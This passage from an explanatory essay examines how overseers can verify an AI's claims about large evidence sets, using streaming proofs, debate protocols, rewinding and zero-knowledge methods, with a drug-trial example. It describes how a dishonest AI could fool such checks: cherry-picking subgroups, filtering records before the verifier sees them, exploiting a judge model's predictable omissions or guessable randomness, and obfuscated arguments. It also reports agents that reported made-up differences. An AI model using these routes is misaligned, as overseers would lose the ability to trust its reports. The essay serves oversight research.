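They also write that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the lower bound, but their upper bound is that low only for small circuits. With $n^3$ gates it is 63 queries, so the number does depend on the complexity of the problem, although a person could still read 63 bits easily.

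### Reading little and remembering little

Debate query complexity measures how much a judge reads, whereas the streaming models measure how much a verifier remembers. The two can differ enormously. For a list of $2^{20}$ bits, two simple tasks have these costs:

| Task | Bits to read without debaters | Bits to read with debaters | Memory for one pass without a prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 1,048,576 | 23 | 1 bit |
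| What is the entry at a position named after the list? | 21 | 21 | At least about 80,000 bits |

To decide whether the number of 1s is odd, a judge working alone has to read the whole list but needs to remember only whether the count so far is odd. To find a single entry, which is the INDEX problem, a judge who can look anywhere in the input reads the 20 bits of the position and then the entry, but a judge who has already seen the list stream past can't go back to look the entry up.

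To use cross-examination, the judge must be able to look up any part of the transcript as well as the data. In the debate about the number of 1s, Alice writes down about a million gate values before Bob points to one of them. A judge that hears the debate once has no reason to note that value as it goes by. If the judge asked Alice to repeat it, she could change it. Bob cannot point first, because Alice would then give the correct value for the gate he chose and put the error elsewhere. The judge therefore faces the INDEX problem again, with Alice's argument as the list.

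The remedy for disputed data works here too, although this is again a deduction. The judge treats the input and Alice's gate values as one list and tracks its low-degree extension at three secret points. After Bob points to a gate, the judge looks up the gate's output and two inputs with Alice's help, and rules against her if she fails a check. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, this takes 528 bytes of memory, but the judge must process all two million bits, since a change to any bit could matter. Alternatively, Alice could commit to her argument with a hash tree, as the companies do in refereed delegation.

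If a task needs little memory, a judge with debaters needs few queries for it. An algorithm that reads $n$ bits once and uses $s$ bits of memory has at most $2^s$ possible memory states at each step. A circuit with on the order of $n \cdot 2^s$ gates can track them, so the judge needs at most about $\log_2 n + s$ queries. The converse is false, because INDEX needs few queries but a lot of memory.

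### When the challenger cannot find the error

Cross-examination works only if Bob can always find Alice's mistake. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study debaters with limited computing power, who may not be able to tell which part of a long argument is false. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob picks one at random, Alice breaks that one down the same way, and after $d$ levels a human judges a single simple claim.

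How often this catches a false claim depends on how much evidence Alice has to misreport. Suppose she argues that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it, when a majority would be enough. If her claim that the assumption is justified is false, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of these with a probability of at least 1/4. If Alice had claimed the support of only 50 papers, she might have needed to misreport only one, and Bob's chance of picking it would have been 1/50.

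Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, $\rho$. If Bob samples with the best possible probabilities, his guaranteed chance of picking a false claim is $1/\rho$. The protocol sets a limit on $\rho$, and Alice loses immediately if her argument's $\rho$ exceeds it. Otherwise, each run catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. For $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs, each with one human judgment, are enough to catch a false claim with probability at least 99%. Checking every simple claim would take $99^5$ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

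The limit on $\rho$ excludes some valid arguments. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its supporting claims to be true, as in a long mathematical proof, then $\rho$ is 99, and an honest Alice loses if the limit is below 99.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only through individual verdicts can do much better. When the simple claims are all different and every level has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the verdicts Bob obtains while preparing his case and those the judge gives must together number on the order of $\rho^d$. An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, needs only one verdict from the judge, but the debaters' work grows with the total number of simple claims, which is $q^d$ if each claim splits into $q$ parts.

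## Overseers who cannot keep the evidence an AI cites

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and three investigators later had to work out what the agents had done. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about seven years to read them all. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had other AI agents do most of the reading.

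An overseer in this position has to judge claims about evidence that nobody can hold in memory. Streaming verifiers face the same difficulty, but no published work seems to have applied their protocols to the oversight of AI. The comparison here is therefore a deduction from theorems that researchers proved for other purposes. Those theorems help an overseer only under five conditions:

- The overseer saw all the evidence once, from a source the AI did not control.
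- The evidence did not change after the AI began to argue.
- The overseer computed a secret random summary of the evidence without error.
- The claim is a precisely defined function of the data.
- The AI has not seen the secret.

### A count for a subgroup chosen later

Suppose the trials of a new drug produce a billion records, each one patient's report for one week. Each record includes the patient's age, whether the patient took the drug or a placebo, and the answers to 32 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient also takes blood thinners. It also includes whether the patient had an adverse event, such as a rash or a heart attack. The overseer's program reads every record once. Months later, an AI that has stored all the records claims that patients aged 65 to 74 who took both the drug and blood thinners had 1,900 adverse events.

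Nobody knew in advance that this subgroup would matter. The answers in each record, including seven binary digits for age, form a 40-digit binary number, so there are about a trillion possible combinations, too many for the program to keep a counter for each. But the claim is a range-sum over the ages with two other digits fixed, which the program can check with the sum-check protocol.

With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the program stores 41 numbers, or 328 bytes, and the AI sends 120 numbers over 40 rounds. If the true number of adverse events is 2,300, the program accepts the claim of 1,900 with probability below $10^{-16}$.

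To turn the count into a risk, the overseer also needs the number of weekly reports in the subgroup and the same two figures for the placebo group. This requires only one more running total, over all reports, because the four checks can run in parallel with the same secret point. Counting the *patients* who had at least one adverse event takes far more communication, because it requires counting distinct items.

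The proof confirms the count but doesn't show that the subgroup was chosen fairly. For each of the 32 questions, a subgroup can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, which gives nearly two quadrillion subgroups even without the ages. An AI could search them for one in which the drug looks harmless by chance, then honestly prove the count. To guard against this, the overseer can choose some of the subgroups itself, using a fresh secret point for each new round of questions.

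### Where the evidence comes from

If the AI had collected the records and removed 400 adverse events before the program saw them, it could prove the count of 1,900 without breaking the protocol, because the program's summary would be missing the same events as the AI's copy. A person or language model reading those records would also be misled. An AI that searches the web for its own evidence is in a similar position, because it decides which pages the overseer sees.

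The best remedy is to have someone else record the evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for checking how AI hardware is used. Network taps copy the traffic, and the system commits to the copy before anyone evaluates it. For text that reaches the overseer through several services, *AEX* (2026) proposes a chain of hashes over the pieces of a language model's output, so the receiver can detect whether anyone has changed, deleted, inserted or reordered a piece, or cut the output short. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the text, the method can only certify which original the final version came from.

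Such methods protect a record only after it has been captured. If a hospital never wrote down an adverse event, a hash cannot reveal the omission.

Evidence can also arrive during the argument. If the AI answers an objection with a new study, the program's summary does not cover it, so the study is another message from the prover. The overseer can treat the study as a new data stream, choosing a new secret point before it arrives, but only if it comes from an independent source. If the overseer has to accept material from the AI, it can at least require a commitment to that material, such as the root of a hash tree, before asking any questions. The AI then cannot adapt the material to the questions, though the material may have been false from the start.

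### Who can compute the summary

A person reading one record a second would need 32 years to read a billion records, and nobody can do the verifier's arithmetic in their head. A program would take about a minute to do both at the speed Cormode and colleagues measured for their multi-round verifier in 2011.

A language model can read faster than a person, but the summary has to be exact. A model that misread one record in a million would have a chance of about $e^{-1000}$ of reading a billion records without a mistake. Even if it averaged one mistake per billion records, the chance would be only 37%. Most kinds of mistake cause the overseer to reject an honest AI, because the stored number no longer matches the data. Predictable omissions are more dangerous, because an AI that knows which records the model tends to skip can prove the count for the remaining ones, and the overseer will accept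 that count.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking a claim by asking a model has "no soundness parameter", meaning that nobody can put an upper bound on how often the check accepts a false claim.

METR's investigation provides some evidence of how models handle very long material. One of its analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but adds that the investigation would have been infeasible without the agents. These observations come from a single investigation that relied on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They do not give an error rate, and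 some of the errors were failures of judgement rather than of reading.

The obvious solution is for the model to run a program. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models as provers with and without such tools. On 18 tasks, such as finding a maximum flow, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 12 times with tools and twice without them. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 10 times with tools and twice without. They did not test models as verifiers, but a streaming verifier also depends on long exact computations.

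The AI making the claim also needs a program. On 40 harder tasks that required several rounds of messages, Sol succeeded on an average of 21 and Terra on 9. Shu and colleagues analyzed one run of each model and found that Sol had identified the right method in eight of its failures and Terra in seven. An AI may therefore have the correct count and still fail to prove it. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's successes from 9 to 14.

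An overseer who uses a program has to trust its code. A person can inspect the arithmetic, which takes a few dozen lines. Extracting ages and adverse events from untidy medical records may take much more code, and a mistake there changes what the count means. If the AI being checked wrote that code, its claim and the overseer's summary could contain the same error.

### Keeping the secret from the AI

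A program can draw its secret point from the computer's random number generator and keep it on a machine the AI cannot reach. People and language models are worse at choosing and hiding a secret. A person who checks a report against memory has a sort of secret summary, but people tend to remember the first pages and the most striking cases, so an AI can put its errors elsewhere. A language model acting as judge might write its secret in a log that the AI can read. If the AI is a copy of the same model, it may also be able to predict the judge's "random" numbers.

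Even if the verifier keeps its secret well, it can use it for only one round of questions, because the questions reveal it. A verifier checking an AI system can avoid this problem in a way that the retailer could not with its cloud company. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the verifier saves a snapshot of the AI's state, asks a question, and then restores the snapshot, so the AI does not remember the question.

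Rewinding should also let a streaming verifier reuse its secret point, although this is again a deduction. If the overseer restores the AI to its earlier state after each answer in the polynomial evaluation protocol, the AI never has two lines to compare, so it cannot find the secret point, where they cross.

The guarantee fails if the AI can write to storage that the overseer does not rewind. In the drug example, the AI needs access to a billion records, so the overseer would have to keep them in storage that the AI can read but not change. The overseer must also control the machine the AI runs on. A company that runs its own model on its own servers can keep a log of the questions.

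### "The records show the drug is safe"

This claim is not a function of the data until someone defines "safe". It has several parts, and the overseer needs a different kind of check for each:

| Part of the claim | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | There were 1,900 adverse events in the subgroup | A sum-check |
| Judgements about single records | The drug did not cause this heart attack | A physician who reads the record |
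| Acceptable risk | One extra heart attack per 10,000 patients is worth the benefit | A decision about values |
| Missing data | Patients who left the trial did not leave because of side effects | Evidence from outside the records |

A fixed classifier can turn the judgements into data. If a program that makes no random choices labels each record "caused by the drug" or "not caused by the drug", the number of records with each label is a precisely defined function of the records, and the AI can prove those counts. The proof does not show that the labels are right.

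For a subgroup of this size, a physician can check a sample. Trial records never change, so the overseer's program can also keep the root of a hash tree over them. The check then combines three steps:

1. The AI lists the 1,900 adverse events in the subgroup, with a judgement on the cause of each.
2. The program fetches each of these records from the AI, along with 30 hashes that connect it to the root. It confirms that they are 1,900 different adverse events in the subgroup. Since the sum-check gave the same total, the list cannot have left any out.
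3. A physician reads 60 of the records, chosen at random. If the AI misjudged at least 5% of them, the sample contains a misjudged record with a probability of about 95%.

The sample is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even if 5% of the judgements were wrong. In their proofs for AI oversight, Chen and colleagues similarly assume that a small fraction of wrong human judgements would not change the result. They model human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that the verifier can query but not inspect. They consider the assumption natural because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right means little. If a computation is too sensitive to errors, asking several people each question and taking the majority answer may help.

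Very few queries can be enough under this assumption. In an experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the verifier made about 76 oracle queries to check computations that contained up to 67 million such queries. The oracle was a program that classifies handwritten digits, so the experiment measured how many queries the protocol needs, not how reliable human judges are.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for databases that needs no such assumption. The verifier queries the database's low-degree extension at a single point. It has access to the extension throughout, so unlike a streaming verifier, it does not have to choose that point in advance.

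### Letting a second AI look for the errors

When a judgement about the whole evidence cannot be split into a simple count of records, a second AI can argue against the first. But the second AI may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 92. The third statement is false, because 8,633 is 89 times 97. If the number had hundreds of digits, her opponent Bob could still show quickly that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such a number, so he could not say which of Alice's statements is false.

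*Doubly efficient debate* avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. This is manageable for the 1,900 adverse events. If the argument also has to show that no other record describes an unflagged adverse event, the debaters have to judge each of a billion records.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. He does not have to locate the mistake. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She splits that claim, and the process repeats until a human judges a single simple claim. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and Bob loses the same amount.

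Suppose Alice's argument consists of ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. Alice will most likely pursue a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she hides another mistake among the next ten claims, his error falls to about one point, so she gains very little from the deception.

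An honest Alice, on the other hand, can profit if Bob gives low probabilities to claims that are true. At some point he has to correct his estimates or face the human's verdict, and she earns a reward for the inconsistency. The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so this reward outweighs whatever she lost earlier. Here $\rho$ is the argument's sensitivity to errors in its parts, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues. With $d$ levels, an honest Alice can expect at least

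$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} .$$

For any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her expected reward to about this amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. If she answers half of them correctly, she can therefore expect only about half the reward that honesty guarantees. The 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the 2025 version's definition of sensitivity.

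The guarantee is weaker than soundness in a streaming proof because it concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still reach a wrong verdict on a particular one. Bob's work also grows by a factor of $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each step. This factor is about 1,500 for three claims and ten billion for ten.

A stronger safety claim can have a much higher sensitivity $\rho$. If Alice claims that the drug caused *none* of the 1,900 adverse events, one wrong judgement overturns the conclusion, and $\rho$ for all the judgements together is 1,900. If she instead claims that the drug caused fewer than 100 of them, and attributes 20 to it, at least 80 of her other 1,880 judgements would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed, so $\rho$ is 23.5. The protocol may reject the first claim even if it is true, since an honest Alice may know no robust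 way to argue for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety.

Both kinds of debate assume access to the evidence. In the prover-estimator protocol, every party has the input and can ask for human judgements. An overseer who read the records only once no longer has the input, but can use the root of the hash tree instead, as in the disputes between rival companies. The physician then reads only the record on which the debate ends.

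### Checking confidential evidence

Medical records are confidential, so the drug company may want to convince the overseer without showing anyone the records. Streaming zero-knowledge proofs make this possible for totals, if the overseer's program has already read the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this is not possible in general when the claim depends on an outside judgement or measurement, even if the verifier may work for longer than the original computation took.

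One of their examples is a company that claims to have found a molecule that passes every test in a series of laboratory tests, but wants to keep its structure secret. Suppose no such molecule exists. A dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, pretend it passed, and send the same messages an honest company would send if the molecule really had passed. The verifier can tell the difference only by having the molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore also learn the honest company's secret. The formal proof replaces the test results with random bits, so that nobody can guess the results from the structure.

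Debate does not avoid the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. Chiesa and colleagues show that the secret is not always safe even if only the honest debater knows it and everyone follows the rules.

If every judgement or test result carries a digital signature, the AI can prove that it holds signed answers supporting its claim without revealing the answers or the data. The proof is short and quick to check. It works without an honest opponent, even when a few wrong answers would change the conclusion. It assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and that the signer keeps the signing key private and signs only genuine answers.

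In the drug example, physicians would sign their judgements on individual records, which would prove that the AI had not invented those judgements. But the signatures would not show that the AI had presented all the unfavourable judgements, so the claim has to specify which records need a judgement. The physicians would have to read all of those records, including those that a spot check would have skipped.
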